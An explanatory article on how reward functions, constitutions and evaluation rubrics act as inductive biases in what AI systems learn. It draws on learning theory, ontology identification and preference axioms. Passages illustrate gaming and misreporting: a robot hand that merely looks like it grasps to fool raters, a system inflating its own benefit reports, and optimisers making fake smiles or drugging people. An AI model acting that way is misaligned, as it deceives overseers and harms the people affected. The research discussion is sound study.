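# How value specifications in rewards and evaluations bias what an AI system learns

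## What inductive bias and value specifications are

A machine learning system learns from a limited set of examples, which do not settle how it should behave in other situations. An *inductive bias* is whatever leads the system to adopt one generalisation over another when both fit the data. A *value specification* is any explicit statement of what a system should value that developers use to train or judge it, such as a reward function, a written constitution or a scoring rubric. Whoever writes one must choose which features of a situation matter, what form value takes (such as a single number or a ranked list of duties) and often which moral theory is right. Those choices can act as an inductive bias. Two teams could start from the same examples, write different specifications, and end up with systems that behave differently in situations neither team considered.

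The effect has no settled name, and work on it is spread across learning theory, the philosophy of induction and research on language models. Every learner provably needs a bias, but the claim that value specifications supply some of it is an argument supported by a few recent experiments.

### Why every learner has a bias

The standard definition of inductive bias comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. As Gordon and Desjardins (1995) quote him in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argued in 1980 that a set of examples rules out some generalisations but leaves others, which he called the version space. Since all of these fit the data, a learner needs some other basis for choosing among them before it can go beyond the cases it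 already has. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of the many senses of "bias" in AI, lists bases that Mitchell thought useful: knowledge of the domain, a preference for simplicity, analogy with earlier lessons and, most relevant here, the intended use of what the system learns. The review also points out that the version space contains a generalisation that gets every new case wrong, so a biased learner can do as badly as an unbiased one, or worse, and the word "bias" in this sense implies neither praise nor blame.

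In an example from Gordon and Desjardins, a learner must work out which blocks stay put on a table. It receives a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. If the learner can use only shape, it concludes that cubes are stable and spheres are not. If it gives priority to size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. Both conclusions fit the two examples, but they give opposite predictions for a small blue sphere. Gordon and Desjardins count the list of features available to a learner as part of its representational bias, and call the order in which it searches through hypotheses its procedural bias. They call a representational bias strong when it leaves few hypotheses and correct when the right one is still among them, so a strong bias can easily be incorrect.

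A *hard* bias excludes some generalisations, while a *soft* bias makes some more likely without excluding any. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warned of a hard bias, in which a fixed language makes a concept impossible to describe and therefore impossible to learn. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the convolutional network as the textbook example of a hard bias. Its designers remove connections from a general network and force others to share values, so that it handles a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears in an image. The paper's example of a soft bias is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The curve can bend as much as the data require, but it comes out straight when the points lie along a line, because higher-power terms are penalised more heavily.

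The difference shows up in a standard guarantee that Wilson discusses. Let $P(h)$ be the weight that hypothesis $h$ has before any data arrive, $\hat R(h)$ its error rate on $n$ training cases and $R(h)$ its expected error rate on new ones. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

A small $P(h)$ loosens the guarantee, but only modestly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of $P(h)$. More examples tighten it again. If $P(h)$ is zero, the bound is infinite and no amount of data helps. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the training cases. This limit matters a good deal for values, because the moral cases that worry people tend to come from somewhere else.

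Large neural networks seem to work mostly by soft bias. In a debate over language models and human language learning, the commentators Rawski and Heinz objected that any learner operates under a hard constraint because its class of possible hypotheses is fixed. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics, accepts that such limits exist but argues that the soft constraints inside large networks explain more about what those networks learn.

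The *no-free-lunch theorems* of the 1990s are the reason for thinking that no algorithm, however good, can do without a bias. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an algorithm that predicts each morning for three days, from the previous days alone, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Whatever an algorithm predicts on a given morning, one continuation of the history makes it right and the other makes it wrong, so right and wrong predictions balance out. Each of the 128 algorithms, sensible or absurd, makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every algorithm does exactly as well as a coin toss.

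Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject some readers' conclusion that all learning algorithms are therefore equally good, because the averaging treats every history as equally probable, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Their criticism leaves intact the more modest claim that no procedure that works from data alone succeeds in every possible world, so each has a bias that suits some worlds and fails in others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Real datasets are highly compressible, unlike nearly all the datasets over which the theorem averages, and neural networks favour compressible patterns even before training. One flexible learner that favours simplicity can therefore do well in many domains. Simplicity probably helps less with values, for a reason that a small example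 below illustrates.

### The kinds of value specification

A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes, which training then tries to maximise. For a game the score may do. For an assistant's answers nobody can write the rule down, so developers usually train a *reward model*, a network that scores outputs, on comparisons in which people pick the better of two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) sets out the common recipe. It assumes that a person prefers course of events $h$ to $h'$ with probability

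$$\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t) - \sum_t r(s'_t)\Big),$$

where $r$ is the reward of each state along the way and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Training then adjusts $r$ until the observed choices become as likely as possible. The formula already contains an assumption about people, namely that they judge a course of events by adding up the worth of its moments.

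A *constitution* is a written set of principles that developers use to produce or grade training examples. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which Anthropic published in 2022. Developers take prompts that tend to draw harmful answers, have a model criticise and revise its own answers using the constitution, and train on the results.

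Developers use reward models and constitutions in *post-training*. Pretraining on a large amount of text first produces a *base model*. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning on examples and optimisation against preferences or rewards.

*Evaluations* come after training and also contain value specifications, because someone has to choose which qualities to look for. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) scores models partly on compliance with the company's published rules of conduct and partly with rubrics for concern about long-term outcomes, respect for human agency and prosocial reasoning.

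### Benefit and promises

An invented example shows how a specification can act as an inductive bias. Suppose actions have two yes/no features: whether they do more benefit than harm, and whether they break a promise. A rule of permissibility must give a verdict on each of the four resulting kinds of action, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The learner is told that a beneficial action that breaks no promise is permissible, and that an action that is not beneficial and breaks a promise is impermissible. Four of the 16 rules fit both verdicts.

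| Rule that fits both verdicts | Beneficial, breaks a promise | Not beneficial, breaks no promise |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible if beneficial | permissible | impermissible |
| Permissible if no promise is broken | impermissible | permissible |
| Permissible only if beneficial and no promise is broken | impermissible | impermissible |
| Permissible if beneficial or no promise is broken | permissible | permissible |

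For each unseen case, two of the four remaining rules give one answer and two give the other. Any pair of guesses is entirely right under one rule, half right under two, and entirely wrong under one, which is a small example of the no-free-lunch result.

Adding a specification whose only term is benefit limits a learner to four rules: everything is permissible, nothing is, beneficial actions are, or non-beneficial actions are. Only "beneficial actions are permissible" fits both verdicts. By the same reasoning, a specification whose only term is promises leaves only "actions that break no promise are permissible." The two learners fit the same evidence perfectly but disagree on both unseen cases. A general preference for simplicity could not choose between their rules, because each uses one feature and they are equally short. It could at most rank both above the two-feature rules.

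These are hard biases. A specification could instead set a soft bias by giving the benefit rule a weight of 0.7 and the other three surviving rules 0.1 each. The learner then assigns a probability of 0.8 to a beneficial promise-breaking action being permissible. If a third verdict shows that this action is impermissible, two rules remain with equal weight, and the learner is undecided about the last case, as it should be. The learner with the hard benefit-only bias has no rule left that fits, so it will always misclassify something unless someone gives it a larger vocabulary.

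### The central claim

The example suggests a general argument:

1. Examples underdetermine values: several incompatible sets of values fit the same evidence.
2. The specification determines which differences in behaviour earn reward.
3. Learning follows reward.
4. So the specification narrows what the system learns.

The underdetermination premise is the safest. It applies to moral verdicts as well as to the oatmeal example, and it also applies when a system infers people's values from their behaviour.

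The premise about reward is close to true by definition, but the benefit-only and promise-only specifications give the same scores to the two cases the learner received. If a specification did nothing but score those cases, the choice between the two specifications would make no difference to training. The argument therefore fails unless the specification also affects the learner in at least one of three other ways. It may grade new outputs that the system produces during training, including some that the two specifications would score differently. Its text may be part of the training material. Or, as in the example, it may limit the features from which a reward model computes its score.

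"Learning follows reward" is an empirical premise, and the most contestable one. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward does not usually become the thing a trained agent wants. Reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever internal routines led to picking up trash, and what the agent ends up valuing depends on which routines those were. This is a reason not to assume that a system trained on a benefit score will come to value benefit. The weaker premise that what a system learns depends on its reward still holds, because a different reward strengthens different routines. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trains reward models on different base models with identical data and settings, and traces differences in the values they express to the base model, so the specification is one influence among several.

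For the same reason, a restriction that is hard as specified may be soft in practice. A reward function with no term for promises cannot express their importance, but a language model trained on it learned about promises throughout pretraining and may still treat them as binding. "Narrows" in the conclusion is therefore best read as "shifts the odds", with ruling something out completely as the special case.

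### Bias or target?

An obvious objection is that a reward function specifies what to learn, so calling it a bias confuses the problem with the method for solving it. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, takes roughly this view of loss functions (the measures of error that training minimises) and fairness criteria. On his account, these choices define the learning problem, and underdetermination arises only afterwards, when an algorithm needs further assumptions to get from the data to a solution.

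The distinction is sensible, but common usage doesn't follow it. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats changes to an agent's objective, such as capping its rewards or discounting later ones, as a way to add inductive bias. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) likewise counts the assumptions behind the choice of loss function as inductive bias. Sterkenburg concedes that the separation becomes hard to maintain in real systems. One of his examples is a network for reading handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989. The natural measure of error there is the share of wrong answers, but the engineers changed the target to squared error because the training method needs a smooth function.

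To test whether a specification acts as an inductive bias, whatever we call it, we can hold the examples fixed, change the specification, and see whether the verdicts on unseen cases change. Much of the dispute is about what the specification is compared with. A benefit-only reward is simply the target if the goal is "maximise benefit", but if the goal is to capture the values of the people who supplied the two verdicts, it is an assumption that their evidence did not support, since they may well have cared about promises.

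The test has a strict and a loose version. In the strict version, the two specifications agree on every training case, so any later difference must come from how the system generalises. In the loose version, only the prompts stay the same, and each specification produces its own model answers or grades. The specification still causes any change in verdicts, but part of that change is the ordinary result of training on different answers. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* uses the loose version, comparing models trained on similar prompts and equal numbers of examples under four constitutions based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue and subordination.

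An experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the strict version, though it isn't about moral verdicts. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model carried both habits over to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned a second copy on the same examples, with the line "You always speak in Spanish." added before each one. When tested without that line, this copy answered unrelated questions in English, but still often in capitals. A line about capitals instead reduced the capitals but not the Spanish. The effect also depended on the line's wording. Fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code tends to make models misbehave in other ways too. In a companion experiment, a line that described the fault in the code prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, while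 a similar line that didn't mention the fault failed to do so.

Adding one sentence of description, with the demonstrated answers unchanged, can therefore determine which of two traits generalises. This is only an analogue of the test, because the added sentence is an instruction rather than a statement of values. Naming the trait kept it from spreading, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change overall. This result is a reason to doubt that writing a value into the training material will always strengthen it.

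The choice of unseen cases affects what the test shows. *MedConstBench* (2026) compares ten models on medical-ethics questions under four constitutions. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed the most, while scores for beneficence, already high without any constitution, hardly changed. A test on beneficence alone would have suggested that constitutions have little effect. It also matters how close the test cases are to the training material. OpenAI trained versions of one model on stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, before the reasoning stage of post-training. The versions differed clearly on questions close to the stories, but their average scores did not differ significantly on tests of the models acting as agents. There are also more formal versions of the test, such as the inductive bias probe.

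### What the bias is not

The digit reader helps distinguish a specification's bias from skewed data and architectural bias, because all three are present in one small system. The training images came from zip codes on mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and the network failed on some styles of handwriting absent from that sample. This is *skewed data*, which different examples would fix. The network was convolutional, so it favoured patterns that hold anywhere in the image. This is *architectural bias*, which belongs to the learner. The specification is the squared-error score. To find out which of the three causes a given behaviour, one can change each in turn while keeping the other two fixed. In language models, the behaviour may also come from the base model and whatever it absorbed in pretraining.

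*Reward hacking* is the concept most easily confused with the bias. It occurs when a system scores well on the stated reward but fails to do what its designers wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* describes the danger as one of optimising a proxy for the true reward, which may, for instance, overlook side effects. An assistant trained on the benefit score is reward hacking if it learns to inflate its own reports of benefit. If it instead estimates benefit honestly and breaks a promise whenever doing so increases the total, it has learned what the specification favoured, and there may be no exploit to find. The two do overlap, since someone who regards promise-keeping as part of the true reward could fairly call the broken promise an overlooked side effect, and therefore hacking. But hacking depends on a gap between the stated and the true reward, and tends to get worse as optimisation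 gets stronger. The bias concerns which rule the system applies to new cases, and it can be present in a weak learner that exploits nothing. It can also be welcome, when the specification steers the learner towards the rule its designers meant.

### Four routes

A specification can carry bias through its *vocabulary*. If it has no term for promises, a reward computed from it cannot distinguish a kept promise from a broken one. It can also carry bias through its *form*. Giving each outcome a single number implies that enough benefit outweighs any promise, unless someone builds in an exception, whereas a ranked list of duties may imply that no benefit does. *Moral content* is the most visible source of bias, as when a constitution states that only consequences matter. The fourth source, *selection by evaluation*, needs no training signal. A developer who trains ten models, scores them on a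 benchmark that rewards beneficial outcomes and releases the one with the highest score has favoured the benefit rule, even if no reward function contained it.

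## The distinctions a specification can draw

A reward function scores a description of what happened. For a chess program, the description might be the final position on the board. For an assistant, it might be the text of an answer, without the steps that produced it. Whoever chooses the description also chooses an *ontology*, the set of objects, features and distinctions the specification uses to describe the world. That choice determines which differences in behaviour can affect the score.

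### Rewards computed from a description

Let $\phi(s)$ be the description of a state $s$ (which may include the latest action), and suppose that the reward depends on the state only through this description, so that $r(s) = g(\phi(s))$ for some rule $g$. A *policy* $\pi$, the system's rule for choosing actions, gives each course of events $\xi = (s_0, \dots, s_T)$ a probability $P^\pi(\xi)$. The policy's expected return is

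$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\xi} P^\pi(\xi) \sum_{t} \gamma^t g(\phi(s_t)),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Courses of events with the same sequence of descriptions $z = (z_0, \dots, z_T)$ have the same inner sum. Grouping them gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{z} P^\pi_\phi(z) \sum_{t} \gamma^t g(z_t),$$

where $P^\pi_\phi(z)$ is the total probability of all the courses of events whose description is $z$. The policy now appears only in $P^\pi_\phi$. Two policies that produce the same distribution of description sequences therefore earn the same expected return, whatever $g$ is. Adjusting the numbers in the reward can't separate them, and only a different $\phi$ can.

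In the benefit-and-promise example, let $\phi$ record only whether an action does more benefit than harm. Suppose an assistant receives ten requests and can act beneficially on eight of them, either by keeping a promise or by breaking one. One policy always keeps the promise and another always breaks it. Without discounting, both policies score 8 if each beneficial action earns a reward of 1, and both score 80 if it earns 10.

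The result is limited because it applies to whole sequences of actions. If people stop making requests after a broken promise, the promise-breaking policy will produce fewer beneficial actions later. The benefit score will then favour keeping promises, but only to the extent that keeping them leads to more beneficial actions.

A richer description has a drawback too. Adding a third yes/no feature to the example raises the number of possible rules from 16 to 256, and the number that fit the two verdicts from four to 64. A designer who adds a distinction has to either find evidence about it or leave the learner to settle it in some other way.

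Sometimes the description is narrow because the grader sees too little. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand was sometimes only in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on video. In another experiment they mention, a simulated overseer could not tell whether the system had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the system learned to approach the ghost.

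### When the learner's ontology changes

A specification that assumes one model of the world can fail when a capable learner adopts another, as it may. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines programmers who want a system to produce diamond. They think in terms of atoms, so they label training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in the system's world model. The system then develops a nuclear model of physics, which contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no carbon.

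Soares points out that such a system would not do nothing, but would act on whatever small probability it still gave to the old physics. If it is 99.99% confident in the nuclear model, and every outcome scores zero under that model, then only the remaining 0.01% affects how it ranks plans. The system would therefore choose its plans for a world in which carbon atoms are fundamental.

The *ontology identification* problem is how to find, inside the learner's current model, the things that the labels referred to. A chemist would identify carbon by the six protons in its nucleus, but the labels do not contain that fact. Soares suggests that a system might reinterpret its training data each time it finds a better model of what produced the data. He considers this promising but far from a usable method.

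Four years earlier, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had described the same predicament as an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent adopts a new ontology where its original goal may have no clear meaning. Designers could avoid this by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this approach because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

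De Blanc instead translates between the two ontologies. Let $U$ score the states of the old ontology, and let $\tau$ map each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over old states. The score of a new state is then the average of $U$ over that distribution. De Blanc chooses $\tau$, and a companion map in the other direction, so that each model simulates the other's transitions and predicts the same observations as closely as possible.

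He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The new right end therefore gets a score of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

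Suppose instead that the agent's goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells. In the old corridor, that cell is both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, the middle cell is two steps from the left end, and the fourth cell is one step from the right end. De Blanc's map gives the fourth cell a score of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the agent will stand in the fourth cell, which is the wrong one if the designer meant "two steps from the left". The original goal fitted both descriptions, and the translation method determined which one carried over, so the method is itself an inductive bias.

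De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, becomes impractical when there are many, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

### The pointers problem

The designers in the diamond example could define their goal exactly, but most human values don't start with an exact definition. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people's values are functions of *latent variables*, which people infer rather than observe directly. For example, a person wants others to be happy, including people they will never meet, and not just to see smiling faces. The inputs to that person's values are therefore parts of their model of the world, and some of these may correspond to nothing outside it, as in Wentworth's example of someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

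He imagines an AI system that learns a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news coverage of mass graves. If the pictures don't show the killings, the person ranks the world as though no one had been killed. The system may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. In the notation above, $\phi$ is the set of pictures, while the person cares about what happened.

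A system meant to help a person predicts badly if it plans with that person's model of the world, because it inherits the model's mistakes. The system's own model is better, but it may not define the variables that the person's values depend on.

A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), separates this mismatch from several problems that tend to accompany it. For example, people's behaviour is consistent with more than one set of values, and people can't evaluate complicated options well, even by their own standards. If both problems were solved, a system would have a perfect statement of human values, but it would still be in concepts that the system doesn't use.

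The post uses depression as an example. People often treat it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI system models all the links between the symptoms but has no variable for depression itself. If it could work out what people were asking for, it could probably treat them better than a system that shared their cruder model. It should not just convince them that the depression has gone.

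*Clarifications/Variations* also doubts that translation is the right remedy, since even the best available translation between two ontologies may be bad. It proposes instead that the system's estimates should track what people care about, as judged by those people. Someone can trust an expert psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own without sharing the psychiatrist's theory. This seems a better standard than literal translation for a concept like depression, but it relies on people being able to tell when a system deserves that trust.

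### Modelling what evaluators believe

Lang and Forré express part of the problem in linear algebra. They assume a person cares about a finite list of features. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ be the vector of how strongly each feature is present in a course of events $\xi$, and let $R$ be the vector of how much the person likes each feature. The true value of $\xi$ is $G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \cdot R$. An ordinary discounted reward is the special case in which each possible step from one state to the next counts as a feature.

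The person sees an observation $o$ rather than $\lambda(\xi)$, forms beliefs $\epsilon(o)$ about how strongly the features are present, and gives the rating $\epsilon(o) \cdot R$. A *human belief model* consists of the list of features, the maps $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and a linear space $\mathcal{V}$ of candidate reward vectors. Lang and Forré ask how much of $G$ we can recover if we know the belief model and all the ratings but not $R$.

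Suppose that $R'$ belongs to $\mathcal{V}$ and that $\epsilon(o) \cdot R' = 0$ for every observation. Then $R$ and $R + R'$ produce exactly the same ratings, yet they can disagree about the value of $\xi$, by $\lambda(\xi) \cdot R'$. The set of all such disagreements is the *ambiguity*:

$$\text{Amb} = \{\, \xi \mapsto \lambda(\xi) \cdot R' \;:\; R' \in \mathcal{V},\ \epsilon(o) \cdot R' = 0 \text{ for all } o \,\}.$$

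A belief model is *complete* if the ambiguity contains only zero, so that the ratings determine $G$. This holds whenever every $\lambda(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the belief vectors. If $\lambda(\xi) = \sum_o c_o\, \epsilon(o)$, multiplying both sides by $R$ shows that the true value of $\xi$ is the same weighted sum of the ratings. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reward vector, the model is complete only if every $\lambda(\xi)$ is such a sum.

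In one of Lang and Forré's toy examples, an evaluator rates blocks of code and cares about four features. The feature strengths below are theirs, but the ratings are invented and follow from weights of −5 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

| Block | Vulnerability (as believed) | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
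| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 (in fact 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

In the first four blocks, the rating of block D implies a weight of 3 for validity. Block A's rating then implies −2 for syntax errors, block B's implies 1 for simplicity, and block C's is consistent with these weights. The vulnerability column contains only zeros because the evaluator missed the flaw in D, so any weight on vulnerability fits the ratings. A function that rewards vulnerable code therefore fits them as well as the true reward function does.

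Adding block E, in which the evaluator spots a vulnerability, removes the ambiguity, because its rating gives the missing weight, −2 − 3 = −5. We can then also correct the evaluator's rating of block D from 3 to −5 + 3 = −2.

The correction works only because the belief model records that the evaluator missed the flaw in D. Someone who assumed the evaluator saw everything would treat D and E as having identical features but different ratings, 3 and −2. A least-squares fit would then give vulnerabilities a weight of −2.5, half the true penalty.

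In practice, completeness therefore requires only that evaluators sometimes notice each harmful feature that can occur, and that their observations vary enough to separate it from the others. If raters never notice a broken promise, their ratings don't constrain its weight at all.

An assumption can also take the place of evidence. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child, Alice, rates three stories, none of which is scary, so her ratings give no direct evidence of whether she likes scary stories. If we assume that children's liking for scary stories is always the exact opposite of their liking for moral lessons, the space $\mathcal{V}$ shrinks and the ambiguity disappears. This hard bias is useful if the assumption is true, but if Alice likes both, the method will still give a single confident answer that is wrong.

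The theory is exact, but in practice it would apply only approximately. It assumes that value is linear in the features, that people can report ratings as numbers and that someone knows what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré relax the last assumption by allowing any complete model that can represent everything the true one can, but they leave all experiments and an approximate version of the theory to future work.

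### What a pretrained model already knows

Much of this worry predates large language models, which learn about promises, carbon and depression in pretraining, whether or not these concepts appear in their reward. This is a serious objection to the view that the concepts in a specification limit what the system learns.

There is reasonable evidence for it. Lang and Forré cite a line of research in which simple linear maps recover human concepts from the internal activity of large models. Their own practical proposal depends on this because it replaces a hand-written list with a pretrained model's internal features. *Natural Latents* (2025) offers theoretical support. It considers two agents who make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain them with different latent variables, and proves conditions under which one agent's variables must be a function of the other's. The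 result still holds when the conditions are only approximately met. The paper also argues that human and neural-network concepts have converged to a high degree.

The objection is probably right for everyday concepts. Chemists could still identify carbon after physicists discovered the proton, and a model that learned from their textbooks probably could too. The objection is weaker for concepts whose boundaries people dispute, such as harm or consent, because there may be no single human variable for the model's features to match.

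But knowing a distinction doesn't settle whether a system will act on it. Post-training commonly maximises expected reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. In the usual form of this penalty, the best policy for a prompt $x$ gives each answer $y$ a probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two answers have the same description under $\phi$, they have the same reward, so the exponential factors cancel and

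$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y' \mid x)}.$$

Suppose an assistant starts out nine times as likely to keep a promise as to break it, in a case where both answers would be equally beneficial. Ideal training on the benefit score would leave that ratio unchanged, so the assistant's choice would still depend on its earlier training. A model that started with the opposite habit would keep it under the same reward, however much it was optimised.

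In real training, a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one task can change its behaviour on others, as with insecure code. Training may therefore change the model's starting habit, and nothing in the reward would restore it.

A learner without earlier training has no such default. Soares describes a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. On an idealised model of the board, it would have produced a self-contained oscillator. On real hardware, it turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. An engineer would have dismissed that design without thinking about it, but the task didn't rule it out and the algorithm had no engineering knowledge with which to reject it.

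Like the assistant, a reward model usually starts from a pretrained network, and research has found that reward models inherit values from their base models. A reward model fitted to comparisons that never involve promises may therefore still give promises some weight, determined largely by its pretraining, whereas a hand-written benefit score gives them a weight of exactly zero. The training data are equally uninformative about promises in both cases, but the reward model may push the assistant towards or away from them, while the benefit score does not change the assistant's habits.

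### When an ignored feature correlates with a rewarded one

Exact ties are probably rare. If breaking the promise is a little more beneficial and earns $\Delta$ more reward than keeping it, the odds of keeping it fall from 9 to $9e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. The odds are even when $\Delta$ is about 2.2 times $\beta$, and at five times $\beta$ the assistant keeps the promise only about 6% of the time. Although the reward has no term for promises, it has trained the assistant to break them. The assistant's understanding of promises doesn't prevent this, because only the penalty on moving away from the starting model preserves its habit of keeping them.

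If keeping promises usually brings more benefit, the same formula strengthens the habit of keeping them. The system may then have learned to keep promises as such, or to keep them only when doing so brings more benefit. These lead to different behavior only when breaking a promise would do more good.

Soares illustrates this kind of confusion with a well-known story about a classifier trained to find tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, and the classifier learned to measure brightness. Soares calls the story a parable, so it should not count as experimental evidence, but it accurately describes how a learner can fit every label while using a feature that nobody meant to teach.

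Strong optimisation makes the problem worse. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that a system should recognise positive emotions in people's faces, voices and posture, and act to produce many of them. Soares considers three quantities: the number of human-shaped things that appear happy, their size and their moral worth. In ordinary experience nearly all such things are people, so the number is a fair guide to how much happiness there is. But the proposal scores only the number, and a system can maximise that by making tiny figures that imitate smiles, which are easy to produce. Soares quotes Stuart Russell's general point that an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Hibbard later accepted the criticism. In the formula above, a small $\beta$ corresponds to strong optimisation, and a large one keeps the system closer to behaviour that people have already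 seen.

Soares argues that forbidding the imitation figures would not help much, because the system would still maximise the count and would move on to the next best way of raising it, such as drugging people. He would prefer a system that notices which features its training data leave open and asks about them. Knowing what to ask is difficult. He imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks whether people need brains only after its programmers have lost interest. Lang and Forré's algebra can identify the directions the data leave open, but only among features that someone has already listed. A pretrained model's knowledge could be most useful here, because it could suggest which missing features people are likely to care about. Designers could then collect comparisons in which benefit stays the same and only the promise varies.

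## The orderings that rewards and preference models can express

A designer who includes promises in the description of a situation must still specify how much they count. Training compares policies by their expected total reward, and some orderings of outcomes can't be expressed through sums and averages, whatever the numbers are. The designer may therefore be unable to make promises outrank any amount of benefit.

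### The reward hypothesis

According to the *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, rewards can express any goal, because every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference relation over *histories* (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some history length onwards, it always produces a lottery that is at least as good. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest transition $t$ (an observation and the action taken). Each transition also has its own discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

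Under these assumptions, a Markov reward represents the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. There is then a utility $u$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed in front of it, and the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its histories. Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to justify maximising expected utility. Because the theorem runs in both directions, each axiom marks out a kind of value that no Markov reward can represent.

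*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of lotteries, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, so it can't have no view. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) regard this as a real restriction, and borrow an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A stick can't be called greater than a billiard ball until someone names a respect in which to compare them, such as length or mass. The same may be true of happiness and justice.

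*Transitivity* rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This seems a reasonable requirement for one person's goals, but a group's combined preferences can easily violate it.

*Independence* requires that if A is at least as good as B, then A mixed with some chance of a third lottery C is at least as good as B mixed with the same chance of C. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin that decides between C and the chosen lottery. If the coin selected C, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and otherwise A is at least as good. The axiom rules out caring about the mixture as a whole. Suppose a doctor has one kidney to transplant and two equally suitable patients, and thinks it equally good to treat either. Independence implies that tossing a coin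 between them is as good as picking one, so a doctor who prefers the toss because it is fairer violates the axiom.

Limits on averages violate it too. For example, a rule might maximise benefit but allow at most half a broken promise per case on average. It would prefer a benefit of 1 with no broken promise to a benefit of 3 with one, because the second option exceeds the limit. But if each option has only a 50% chance of happening, and nothing happens otherwise, the second has an expected benefit of 1.5 and an average of half a broken promise. That is within the limit, so the rule now prefers the second option. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that goals with constraints can fall outside the theorem.

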